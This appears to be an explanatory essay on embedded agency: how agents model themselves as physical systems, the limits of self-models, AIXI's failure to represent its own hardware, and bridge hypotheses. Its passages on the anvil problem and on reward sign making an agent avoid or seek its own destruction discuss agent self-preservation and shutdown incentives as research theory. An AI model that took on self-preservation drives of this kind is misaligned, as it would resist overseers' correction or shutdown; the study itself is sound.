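# How embedded agents model themselves as physical systems, and what simpler self-models cost

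## Reasoners that are part of the world they model

An embedded agent is a reasoner that is physically part of the world it reasons about, such as a person or a robot that carries its own computer. It reasons using a body, sensors, memory and computing hardware, which make up its physical implementation. These parts obey the same laws as everything around them. They take up space, use energy, heat up and wear out.

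Most theories of rational choice describe a decider that stands outside the world and leave out its own workings. An embedded agent is part of its world, so a full account of that world would have to include a full account of the agent. By a counting argument, the agent cannot hold an account of itself that is both exact and up to date. It therefore uses a simplified self-model (the part of its model of the world that represents the agent). How much this matters probably varies a good deal between reasoners, depending on what the self-model leaves out, what the omission saves, and how much worse the agent does because of it. A more speculative question is whether the omission explains any of the trouble that reasoners have with physics, particularly their own.

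### Alexei and Emmy

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward. If a robot carries parcels around a warehouse, the robot is the agent and the warehouse is its environment. At each moment the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a command to the left wheel. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each history of observations and actions. The value of a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from following it.

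Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use a standard formula for the value of a plan π that starts from a state s:

V_π(s) = U(s) + Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′)

U(s) is what the present state s is worth, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in that state under the plan, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. A plan's value is what the present state is worth plus the average value of the states that may come next. A plan here is a policy that depends only on the current state.

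The formula takes the action as given and doesn't require the state to include the machinery that picks it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment, which interact only through well-defined channels for actions and observations. An agent modelled this way is called a Cartesian or dualistic agent.

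*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI theory nonprofit, explains the contrast with two invented characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and gives back pixels. He can also hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, so he is uncertain only about which game it is. He never has to think about himself, and he can treat himself as a single thing that has no parts and never changes.

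Emmy lives inside her world. She has no function to feed inputs into, because the action she chooses is itself a fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a detailed and accurate model of it, let alone several rival models to test against each other. She is also made of the same stuff as her surroundings, so she can study her own parts, improve them, or lose them in an accident.

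Demski and Garrabrant identify four properties of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts are similar to the parts of the environment. They warn that these properties overlap. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, which makes it unclear where its channels begin and end.

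AIXI is the formal counterpart of Alexei: an ideal learner that considers every computable environment and is not part of any of them. There have been attempts to formalize Emmy, but there is no agreed counterpart. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, so each step of the agent's reasoning is also a change in the environment's state.

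The warehouse robot is an Emmy, even if its engineers wrote its software as if it were an Alexei. The cable to its camera can work loose. Heat from its motors can reach its processor, so the robot's actions can affect the processor without going through the camera.

### How much of itself a memory can hold

Of the four marks, only smallness forces an agent to simplify. Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." They reason that a model of the environment in every detail would have to include every detail of the agent, which would make that part of the model as big as the agent.

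A count of states makes this exact. A memory of N bits can be in 2^N different states. A perfect record of the memory's state has to take a different value for each of them, so the record needs N bits, and that is the whole memory. No bits remain for the parcels, the shelves or the wheels. (Nor would the record be of any use. Every memory is in the state it is in, with no modelling required.)

Suppose instead that the robot has 10 bits of memory and uses 4 of them to describe the whole memory. The memory has 1,024 possible states and the description has 16 possible values, so each value must stand for 64 states on average. If a robot with N bits of memory also tracks M bits of the warehouse, there are 2^(N+M) combinations of memory and warehouse but still only 2^N memory states to represent them. These counts understate the problem because they include only the bits. The chip that stores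 the bits also has a temperature and a great many atoms, whose positions would not fit in the robot's memory even if it stored nothing else.

Ho and colleagues recall a Jorge Luis Borges story about mapmakers whose perfectly detailed map has to be as large as the country. Emmy has a harder problem because her map is inside the country. The map has to show itself, and every change to it changes what it must show.

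### The objection from fractals and quines

One might object that many fractals contain complete copies of themselves. Magnifying a corner of such a fractal shows the entire figure again, in every detail.

This works because a fractal has infinitely many points, and a part of an infinite set can match the whole one for one, as the even numbers match the whole numbers. A finite memory has no such part, so I think fractals are a poor guide to what a robot can do. — 

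Quines make for a better objection, because they are finite.

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own complete text. It can't simply contain a quotation of its whole text, because the quotation would have to include itself, and so on forever. A method that works has two steps.

1. Write some instructions, and next to them store a piece of data that spells out the instructions and nothing else.
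2. Have the instructions use the data twice, first printing it plainly, which reproduces the instructions, and then printing it in quotation marks, which reproduces the data.

An English version fits on one line:

> Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out that same line, character for character. The quoted part describes only the instruction and doesn't need to describe itself, because whoever follows the instruction copies the quoted part directly.

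Quines are one case of a general result, Kleene's second recursion theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states that for every computable rule f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns any text x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. If f turns a description x into a procedure for building the machine that x describes, then e gives a machine that builds copies of itself, like the one the mathematician John von Neumann designed. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, remarks that von Neumann's proof is essentially the same as Kleene's earlier one. He also recalls that von Neumann's design disproved an earlier claim that no physical system could make an extra copy of itself without destroying itself.

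The objection succeeds against a loose reading of Demski and Garrabrant's line, because a program can have access to its own complete text. But it doesn't refute the argument from counting states. A quine has a short description because its text is repetitive, with one half copying the other. A memory full of this morning's camera images has no such pattern. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no compression method can shorten every state of a memory, and fewer than one state in 500 can shrink by ten bits or more.

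### Program, present state and next state

The phrase "a model of itself" covers several different achievements, and the dispute over quines mostly goes away once they are apart.

An agent can store its own program, and doing so often takes little memory. The program has a fixed length and need not change while it runs. The laws of physics may also be short enough to write down. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* says that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

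Tracking one's current state is harder. The state includes the program and everything in working memory, and it changes at every step. Recording it also changes it. If a robot saves a log of its memory at noon, its memory then contains the log itself, which the log doesn't include. The count of states applies in full here, so the robot can't keep a complete record of its present state and have room for anything else. It can follow a few chosen quantities or keep a complete record of some earlier and smaller state.

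A reasoner may also try to compute its own next state before it happens. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* defines prediction ahead of time as emulating a system faster than the system itself runs. Wolpert's later paper examines the extreme case of a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself. He assumes that the universe's evolution is computable and that the computer can run any program and extend its memory as needed. He uses Kleene's theorem to prove that, for any time Δt, some program takes in the present state of everything outside the computer and computes the complete state of the universe at Δt, including the state of the computer.

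However, the computer can never finish computing the answer by time Δt. If it did, its memory at Δt would hold the answer, which consists of the state of the outside world and the state of the computer. But the state of the computer is that same memory, so the memory would have to contain all of itself plus the state of the outside world. This is impossible because a finite string cannot be longer than itself.

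Wolpert gives an example that helps explain the delay. A laptop records the state of the world outside, cuts itself off, and only counts until Δt. Its own state at Δt is easy to describe because it consists of little more than the stored copy and a counter reading. After Δt, the laptop uses the copy to work out what the outside world was like at Δt. It ends up with a correct description of the entire universe, including itself, at a moment that has already passed. Wolpert treats this as a mild form of cheating and shows how to make the laptop compute continually instead, but the delay remains.

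He says he is establishing a logical possibility, not claiming that our universe meets the conditions. A robot with a fixed memory certainly doesn't meet them. His proof concerns complete descriptions, though, so the robot can still forecast that its battery will be flat in an hour. Its own choices may be harder to forecast. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) argues that simulating a decision process is strictly harder than making the decision. An agent that hears a forecast of its own choice can also set out to defy it.

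### Ways to simplify a self-model

An embedded agent therefore has to drop something, and it can do so in at least five ways. The warehouse robot could use any of them.

- It can omit itself. The model contains aisles, shelves and parcels, and actions enter from nowhere.
- It can fix its channels. The robot takes for granted that the camera always shows what is in front of it and that every command reaches the wheels unaltered.
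- It can treat itself as a subagent, a smaller decider inside the whole machine. The wheels, the motors and perhaps some of the memory then count as environment, and the robot can learn about them as it learns about shelves.
- It can coarse-grain itself, which means keeping a few summary quantities (battery at 60%, motors hot) and discarding the detail beneath them.
- It can predict itself statistically from past behaviour. In front of a blocked aisle it has reversed nine times out of ten, so it expects to reverse again, with no account of why.

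A Cartesian agent leaves itself out of its model and treats its input and output channels as fixed, but an agent can make one of these simplifications without the other. A robot may model its own body as an object to steer around corners, yet never consider that its camera might fail. Coarse-graining has a separate problem, which MIRI raises for high-level models in general. Models at different levels of detail don't match perfectly and may contradict one another.

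Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example where statistical self-prediction yields an infinite saving. They distinguish three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations for any actions one might feed in, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts what the two will actually do together. Their example amounts to a hidden coin that one action tosses again and the other leaves alone. After each action, the agent gets an unreliable reading of which side is up.

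A model that predicts the readings for every possible series of actions has to allow for the coin being left alone any number of times in a row. Evidence accumulates over such a run, so there are infinitely many distinct states of belief about the coin, and the model needs all of them. But suppose the agent is a simple controller with three memory states, which tosses the coin, leaves it alone once or twice, and then tosses it again. Because long runs never happen, a joint model of this controller and its coin needs only five states.

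Such a model cannot predict what would follow a third "leave it alone" in a row, because this controller never does that. Baltieri and colleagues build an environment model restricted to the controller's actual behaviour, where any query about an action the controller would not take leads to a special state that marks the query as failed. This seems like a real limitation for an agent that has to make decisions. Predicting its usual behaviour can take very little computation, but only because the model leaves out the alternatives, which the agent needs when it is considering whether to change its habits.

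### Decision loss and modelling cost

To compare simplifications, we need a measure of the harm they do. Ho and colleagues supply most of it by separating the plan someone computes in a simplified model from what happens when they use that plan in the real task. In their example, a person wants to pull a coffee table across the living room, but their model includes only the table and ignores the couch. The plan works perfectly in the model, but in the actual room the person backs into the couch.

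They define the value of a representation as the real-world utility of the plan it leads to, minus the cognitive cost of the representation, which they measure by the number of causes and effects it includes. The same idea can be split into two quantities. Decision loss is the value that an agent forgoes in the real world because it chose by a simplified model. Modelling cost is the memory, time and energy that it spends on learning, storing and running a model. If V* is the real value of the best plan open to the agent, and V_m is the real value of the plan that it picks using model m, then

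decision loss = V* − V_m

and the best model is the one with the smallest sum of decision loss and modelling cost. Since V* doesn't depend on the model, this picks out the same model as Ho and colleagues' rule, as long as both measure costs in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people strike this kind of balance. Ho and colleagues had 161 participants steer a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the theory. In a further experiment, where some obstacles mattered a lot for planning but lay far from the best route, the theory also predicted which obstacles people would remember correctly. These experiments concern only obstacles in the world. They make it plausible that people simplify their models of themselves in a similar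 way, but they don't test that.

The warehouse robot, whose self-model doesn't include heat, chooses between a fast plan and a safe plan for the day's deliveries. The fast plan is worth 10 if it succeeds, but it works the motors hard, and the robot has a 30% chance of overheating and shutting down with nothing delivered. The safe plan is worth 8 and carries no such risk.

| Plan | Value in the robot's model | Value in the real warehouse |
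|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Safe | 8 | 8 |

The robot picks the fast plan, because 10 is more than 8. It gets 7 on average, but the safe plan would have given it 8, so its decision loss is 1. Adding heat to the model would lead it to the safe plan and recover that 1, so the addition is worthwhile only if the extra modelling uses up less than 1.

The robot expects 10 and gets 7, so its forecast is off by 3, but its choice loses only 1. A wrong self-model does harm only when it changes the choice. If the chance of overheating were 10%, the fast plan would be worth 9, and the robot would still be right to pick it, even though it overestimates the plan's value. Ignoring heat does no harm until the risk passes 20%. Above that, the loss grows by 0.1 with each extra percentage point.

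Whether a more detailed self-model is worthwhile also depends on how often the robot faces the choice. If learning about heat takes 20 units of effort once and almost none afterwards, it is worthwhile for a robot that will make a thousand trips but not for one that will make ten. A very crude model may also be enough. For this choice, the robot needs to know only that the fast plan carries a 30% risk of shutdown. Simulating every component on its circuit board would lead to the same decision but take far more computation.

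The robot can't work out its decision loss from its current model. Nothing overheats in that model, so the fast plan is the best one and the loss appears to be zero. Ho and colleagues leave a version of this problem open for people. They test whether people's simplifications are good, but don't address how people find them. The robot's case is easier than most because its failures are recorded. A log of ten fast trips, three of which ended in a shutdown, would be enough to correct the choice without modeling the physics of heat.

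## AIXI, an ideal learner that leaves itself out

The warehouse robot simplifies its self-model because its memory is small. AIXI has unlimited memory and computing time, but it still leaves itself out of its model of the world. This makes it a useful case, because limited computing power can't explain any harm the omission causes.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI from two older theories. Sequential decision theory finds the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts how a sequence will continue when those probabilities are unknown. AIXI uses Solomonoff's theory to assign the probabilities and decision theory to choose its actions.

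### How AIXI learns and chooses

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input, one at a time, and after each action outputs a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. One program might simulate a warehouse and another a chess opponent. AIXI considers all such programs, including many that don't resemble any familiar environment.

Before any experience, AIXI gives each program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, an assignment called the universal prior. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program starts with four times the weight of one that is two bits longer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same rule in terms of an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the environment. Simpler environments are exponentially more likely at the outset.

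AIXI then learns by elimination, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains. After each percept, it discards every program that would have output something else. If the 10-bit program predicted a clear aisle and the camera shows a blocked one, AIXI permanently discards that program. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

To choose an action, AIXI takes a weighted average of the rewards that the surviving programs predict. Suppose only two programs survive, one of 3 bits and one of 4, and AIXI has one action left. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the longer one predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. The weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so left scores 1/8 × 1 = 1/8 and right scores 1/16 × 3 = 3/16. AIXI goes right, even though it assigns the shorter program twice the probability.

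With more than one action to go, the rule becomes

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} R × W

- k is the present step, and m is the last step of AIXI's life.
- a and e are an action and a percept, with the step as a subscript.
- R is the sum of the rewards from step k to step m.
- W is the total weight of the programs that output all the percepts up to step m when they receive all the actions up to step m. A program of ℓ bits has the weight 2^−ℓ, as before.
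- The lengths of the programs depend on the universal computer U that runs them. A universal computer is a machine that can run any program.
- argmax picks the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last term, W, is the total weight of the programs that fit both the actual past and one imagined future. AIXI multiplies that weight by the rewards in the imagined future and adds up the results over all possible futures. The max and Σ signs alternate because AIXI sees the result of each action before it picks the next one. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, while AIXI averages over what the world might do.

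Nobody can run this rule, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever output another percept. Hutter calls this AIXI's major drawback, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) accepts that any practical version has to be an approximation. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that a machine built to the exact definition would compute forever and never act. Any account of AIXI's hardware therefore describes either an approximation or an impossible machine.

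### No place for its own hardware

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, because its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI's formula puts a max in front of every future action, so AIXI plans as though it will still be choosing just as well at step m. The formula has no term for a future in which a damaged or reprogrammed machine chooses the actions.

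The hypotheses can't supply one either. Each program takes actions as inputs and outputs percepts, so it gains or loses weight only by its percepts. Suppose heat disturbs the warehouse robot's processor, making it swerve left on hot afternoons. A program that includes the link from heat to swerving gains no extra weight for it, because AIXI gives the program the swerve as an input, exactly as if AIXI had chosen to swerve.

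AIXI is also missing from its own list of hypotheses, because the list covers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. For example, if the temperature of a room depends on what AIXI's processor is calculating, no program on the list describes that room exactly. Realizability, the condition that the true process is among the hypotheses, therefore fails for worlds where AIXI would have a body.

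Orseau and Ring give a more ordinary example. The people who run an agent may plan to fit new sensors or install faster code. Orseau and Ring argue that AIXI cannot predict such a change to its own code, even in principle.

Leaving AIXI out of its own hypotheses simplifies the mathematics, though it saves no memory or time because AIXI has unlimited computing power. If the hypotheses included AIXI, it would have to predict a computation as hard as its own. The existing proofs avoid this because AIXI is strictly more powerful than anything it models. AIXI could still learn mechanics and electronics from experience, and it could predict what a falling weight does to any computer except the one running AIXI.

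### The anvil

The usual example is a machine that runs an approximation of AIXI and stands beneath an anvil held up by a rope. One of its actions releases the rope. The machine has observed anvils flattening other machines, and a person in its position would reason that they are a physical object too. AIXI only predicts which percepts would follow the release, and some of the programs that fit its history continue to output high rewards afterwards, since nothing so far has contradicted them. If those programs carry enough weight, AIXI releases the rope, and its decision loss is all the reward it would have received over the rest of its life.

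In the discussion under *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), a commenter called V_V replied that a Cartesian agent can evaluate its own destruction as a state of the world in which it has permanently lost its ability to earn reward. V_V is right that AIXI can do this, because some programs output a black image and zero reward forever after the release, and AIXI needs no concept of death to prefer a different future.

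Near misses could make those programs likely. Suppose a falling box knocks out the robot's camera and stops its rewards for a minute, and a heavier box does the same for an hour. A short program that covers both accidents will probably predict something much worse for an anvil. Trainers could help by withholding reward whenever the robot goes near the rope. V_V also notes that people start out with a dualistic picture of themselves and manage to revise it. Even people who believe in souls accept that drugs and injuries change how a person thinks.

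I find this convincing for damage that shows up in the percepts, such as a broken camera or a wheel that doesn't respond to commands, but much less so for damage to the part that chooses actions. If a box jolts the processor and the robot drives in circles for a minute, AIXI's record shows odd actions followed by low rewards. The actions already explain the low rewards, so AIXI doesn't attribute them to the box. Even a hundred such accidents would only confirm that driving in circles leads to low rewards.

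Bensinger similarly replies to V_V that foreseeing its own death is only a small part of what an agent needs, because it also has to understand the physical conditions its computations depend on. He accepts that some crude fix might make AIXI's blind spot harmless, but he isn't confident that any single fix would cover every case.

Part of the anvil problem, though, affects any learner, whatever its self-model. V_V points out that some mistakes are permanent and that no learner can discover which ones by trial and error. Even an embedded agent therefore needs a suitable prior or a supervisor. Its advantage is that it can count itself among the machines an anvil would destroy, provided it has a bridge hypothesis (a rule linking states of its physical model to what it observes).

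AIXI also cannot rely on experience to correct a bad prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) finds that AIXI explores too little and that the bias of its prior never goes away. That bias depends on the universal computer U used to measure program length. The paper constructs a prior under which an AIXI with a finite lifetime considers all actions equally good, whatever it observes.

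### Missing probability as a chance of death

Some programs output a few percepts and then no more, either because they halt or because they keep running without producing another. AIXI can't exclude these programs because no algorithm can identify them all. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the shortfall is

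L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

where e runs over the possible percepts. Their reasoning is that a policy needs a percept before it can give the next action. If no percept arrives, the agent never acts again, and it seems natural to call that death. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats silence exactly like a permanent state that pays 0 at every step. (Their version of AIXI counts the rewards that come before the silence. The one-line formula above drops silent programs altogether.) On this interpretation AIXI has a working estimate of its own mortality, even though nobody put one in.

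Whether an agent avoids a reward of 0 depends on the other rewards available. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example. At each step the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky action that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything first, which leaves the agent with 0 from then on. Rewards are multiplied by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Always taking the risk is worth only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, because the agent has to survive every step up to the one that gives the reward. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, always playing safe is worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent does better by taking the risk.

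| Reward for the safe and the risky action | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. Here it makes a careful agent reckless, because silence still gives a reward of 0, which is now higher than any reward the agent can get by staying alive.

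Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain and immediate death, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

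AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, and each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the risk doesn't exist. If the robot faces a 10% risk of destruction at every step, the true hypothesis gives survival a probability of 90%, while a "safe twin" that describes the same world without the risk gives it 100%. Each step the robot survives therefore multiplies the odds on the true hypothesis by 0.9. If the two hypotheses start out even, the robot gives the true one odds of about 1 to 194 after 50 steps. It can't correct this error, because the only observation that could favour the true hypothesis is its own destruction, which it can't learn from.

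Even seeing other robots wrecked doesn't help, because the safe twin predicts the same wrecks and exempts only the robot whose percepts it is predicting. But the exemption takes extra code. If it takes 20 extra bits, the true hypothesis starts about a million to one ahead, and the robot has to survive 132 steps to erase that lead. Fewer than one robot in a million would last that long. So this false confidence seems to be mainly a problem for robots that survive unusually long by luck, at least when the exemption takes many extra bits.

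Martin and colleagues show that, in the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero for the actions it takes, whatever the true risk. But if AIXI always avoids an action, such as jumping off a cliff, nothing happens to change its estimate of that action's risk. In their words, AIXI comes to believe that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An AIXI that already fears the anvil can therefore go on fearing it.

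Wyeth and Hutter doubt that silence means death, and they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program may stop producing output only because it predicts poorly. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that it could belong to any continuation. They then examine an agent that assumes the worst continuation. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, so this agent gives every policy the same value as before.

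In the example above, the smallest reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and playing safe is worth 1. After the subtraction, these values become −5/3 and −2. The agent takes the risk in both cases, so shifting the rewards no longer changes its choice. But if silence really is death, this agent risks dying in both versions of the game. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and leave open whether some way of rescaling the probabilities would be better.

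### Predicting actions along with percepts

An obvious way to put AIXI back into its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI and examine it in their paper on embeddedness. They say people had usually assumed that it fails, but nobody had proved it.

Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole history, with actions and percepts in a single sequence. It evaluates an action by predicting how the sequence would probably continue if that action came next. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions correctly, so the program that links heat to swerving gains some weight. Joint AIXI also treats its own choice as evidence about what kind of world it is in. But when it plans, it still maximises over later actions, as if it were sure to be there to choose them.

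The new prior has a weakness even in what may be the simplest possible environment, an echo. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the percept is the same digit. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to all the correct percepts so far shrinks to zero. The proof builds on an earlier theorem about sequences in which every second digit copies the one before it. The universal distribution never converges to predicting the copies with certainty for some of these sequences.

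Ordinary AIXI cannot fail in this way, because its model dominates every environment in its class. This means the model always assigns the actual percepts at least a fixed fraction c > 0 of the probability that the true environment assigns them. The echo assigns the correct percepts probability 1, so the probability AIXI's model assigns them never drops below c, however long the history. The probability under joint AIXI's model does drop below c, so that model doesn't dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's model doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either, since using actions as evidence should sometimes help with prediction.

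They also have a positive result for a version of joint AIXI that rescales its probabilities at each step so that those of the possible next symbols add up to 1. In any deterministic environment that keeps supplying percepts, this version's predictions of the next percept approach certainty, whatever actions it takes. The echo is deterministic, so rescaling repairs the failure, which suggests that the missing probability caused it. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem, and they think it unlikely.

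The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. It shows only that bad action sequences exist, and any such sequence must be uncomputable. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce a bad sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They consider the worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those actions.

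*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* identifies the same gap. Even in a computable environment, joint AIXI's own behaviour can produce a history that none of its hypotheses cover. Reflective oracles and an agent called Self-AIXI offer ways to close this gap. But the paper's list of requirements for a theory of embedded intelligence leaves out cases, such as the anvil, in which the agent or the environment changes the agent's policy.

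### An agent made of bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring start from those cases and move the agent into the environment in two steps. They first move its code and memory, which the environment can then read and rewrite, while an outside computer of unlimited power still runs the code. After this step alone, no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

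They then remove the outside computer, so that the environment also runs the agent. If the environment is a computing machine with several tapes, the agent is just the bits on one of them. Its value is

V(π_<t) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_<t) [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

Here π_t is the content of the agent's tape at time t, π_<t is its content at all earlier times, and π_1:t is its content up to and including time t. The function ρ gives the probability of what the tape will hold next, u measures how good the history is, and γ_t is the weight given to time t. The formula has no actions, percepts or max operator. The only choice is the initial program π_1, which the programmers select, up to some maximum length, before the world starts running.

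Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells and scores 1 for every step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square whose heart lasts longest on average. It might have to detect and dodge gliders, and it may drift away from its original cells until it is hard to tell the agent from its surroundings.

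This deals with the anvil most directly, because an initial program that lets the anvil crush it has a low value. It also avoids the puzzles about self-reference. Nobody has to decide in advance how much the agent should know about itself, because the best program has whatever self-model gives it the highest value in that world, which may be none.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The objection seems fair, since the model's formula ranks finished programs without explaining how a good one works, while AIXI's formula describes how to learn and choose, even if no machine can follow it. Orseau and Ring also admit that we know very little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. In the Game of Life, the best possible agent could be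 a block of four cells that never changes, if no gliders ever arrive.

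## A program that must locate itself in its own physics

AIXI judges its hypotheses only by the percepts they predict, so it never has to determine where in the world those percepts arise. But a physicist's theory describes particles or fields without marking any of them as the observer, so an agent has to work out which part of the described world it is before it can test the theory.

Bensinger illustrates the problem with a toy agent called Cai. Cai sees the colours cyan, yellow and magenta in the order CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY and has to predict the next four. Cai supposes that a physical world causes the colours and that it is itself part of that world, rather than looking for a pattern in the letters alone.

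### Cai and its grid

Cai imagines a world made of a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey, and changes by fixed rules that depend only on the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle, so it can sense only its four neighbours. It reads each group of four colours as the states of these neighbours in the order south, west, north, east, with cyan for black, yellow for white and magenta for grey. So CYYM means that the tile below Cai is black, the tiles to its left and above it are white, and the tile to its right is grey.

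The rules of the grid don't mention colours. They may imply that the tile below Cai will turn grey, but to compare that prediction with what it sees, Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis, such as the rule that a grey tile to the south appears as magenta in the first position. Even this small world has 6 ways to pair three shades with three colours and 24 orders in which to read four neighbours. The same physics can therefore be combined with any of 144 bridge hypotheses, which generally predict different colours.

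Cai can also move complexity from one part of its theory to the other. It can keep the simple bridge above and use complicated rules for the grid, or use simpler rules and a more complicated bridge. Both versions can fit all sixteen colours and still predict different colours for the next four.

A sensible agent has to penalise complexity in both its model of the world and the bridge from that model to its experience. If complex bridges carried no penalty, Cai could claim that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each of its atoms to some part of Cai's experience. If Cai accepts only the simplest bridges, it ends up with a world of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

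Bridges can cover an agent's internal states as well as its senses. An agent that reads how much memory it is using, for example, has evidence that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory. People had to discover their own bridge through research. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and later investigators corrected this by opening other people's heads and inferring that their own held the same organ.

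MIRI calls the general problem naturalized induction, which means learning from data in a way that lets a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. Nate Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes it as using sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. He separates this from the problem of how the agent should then act to achieve its goals in that universe.

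### What a bridge costs in bits

A bridge takes bits to write down, so it lowers a hypothesis's weight under the universal prior. Suppose the warehouse robot has a physical hypothesis made of 500 bits of physics and a 40-bit bridge. A Cartesian predictor takes 520 bits and predicts future camera images directly from past ones, with no physics. The predictor is 20 bits shorter, so its prior weight is 2^20, or about a million, times as large.

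Then the camera cable works loose and half the image goes black. The physical hypothesis includes the cable and gives the fault a probability of 1/2. The Cartesian predictor models no part that could come loose, and gives the same image a probability of 2^−30. The fault therefore multiplies the odds on the physical hypothesis by 2^29, which puts it ahead by 2^9, or 512 to 1.

This result depends on which alternatives are compared. One alternative is the Cartesian predictor with a patch that allows for a half-black image. If the patch takes 15 bits and also gives the fault a probability of 1/2, the patched predictor ranks first.

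| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Probability of the fault | Weight after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics with a bridge | 540 | 1/2 | 2^−541 |
| Cartesian predictor | 520 | 2^−30 | 2^−550 |
| Cartesian predictor with a patch | 535 | 1/2 | 2^−536 |

The patched predictor leads the physical hypothesis by 32 to 1, but a smear of grease on the lens requires another patch. If that patch also takes 15 bits, the predictor grows to 550 bits, while the physical hypothesis stays at 540 because its optics already cover grease. If both give the smear the same probability, the physical hypothesis now leads by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. A bridge adds to the hypothesis's length only once, so it is most worthwhile for an agent whose body can go wrong in many ways.

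### The dispute over whether bridges are necessary

Readers of Bensinger's posts raised several objections. One was that bridges aren't logically required, because any theory with a bridge has equivalent theories that describe experience directly. On this view, the bridge is a convenience, and people think in terms of outside objects only because their brains have special machinery for it.

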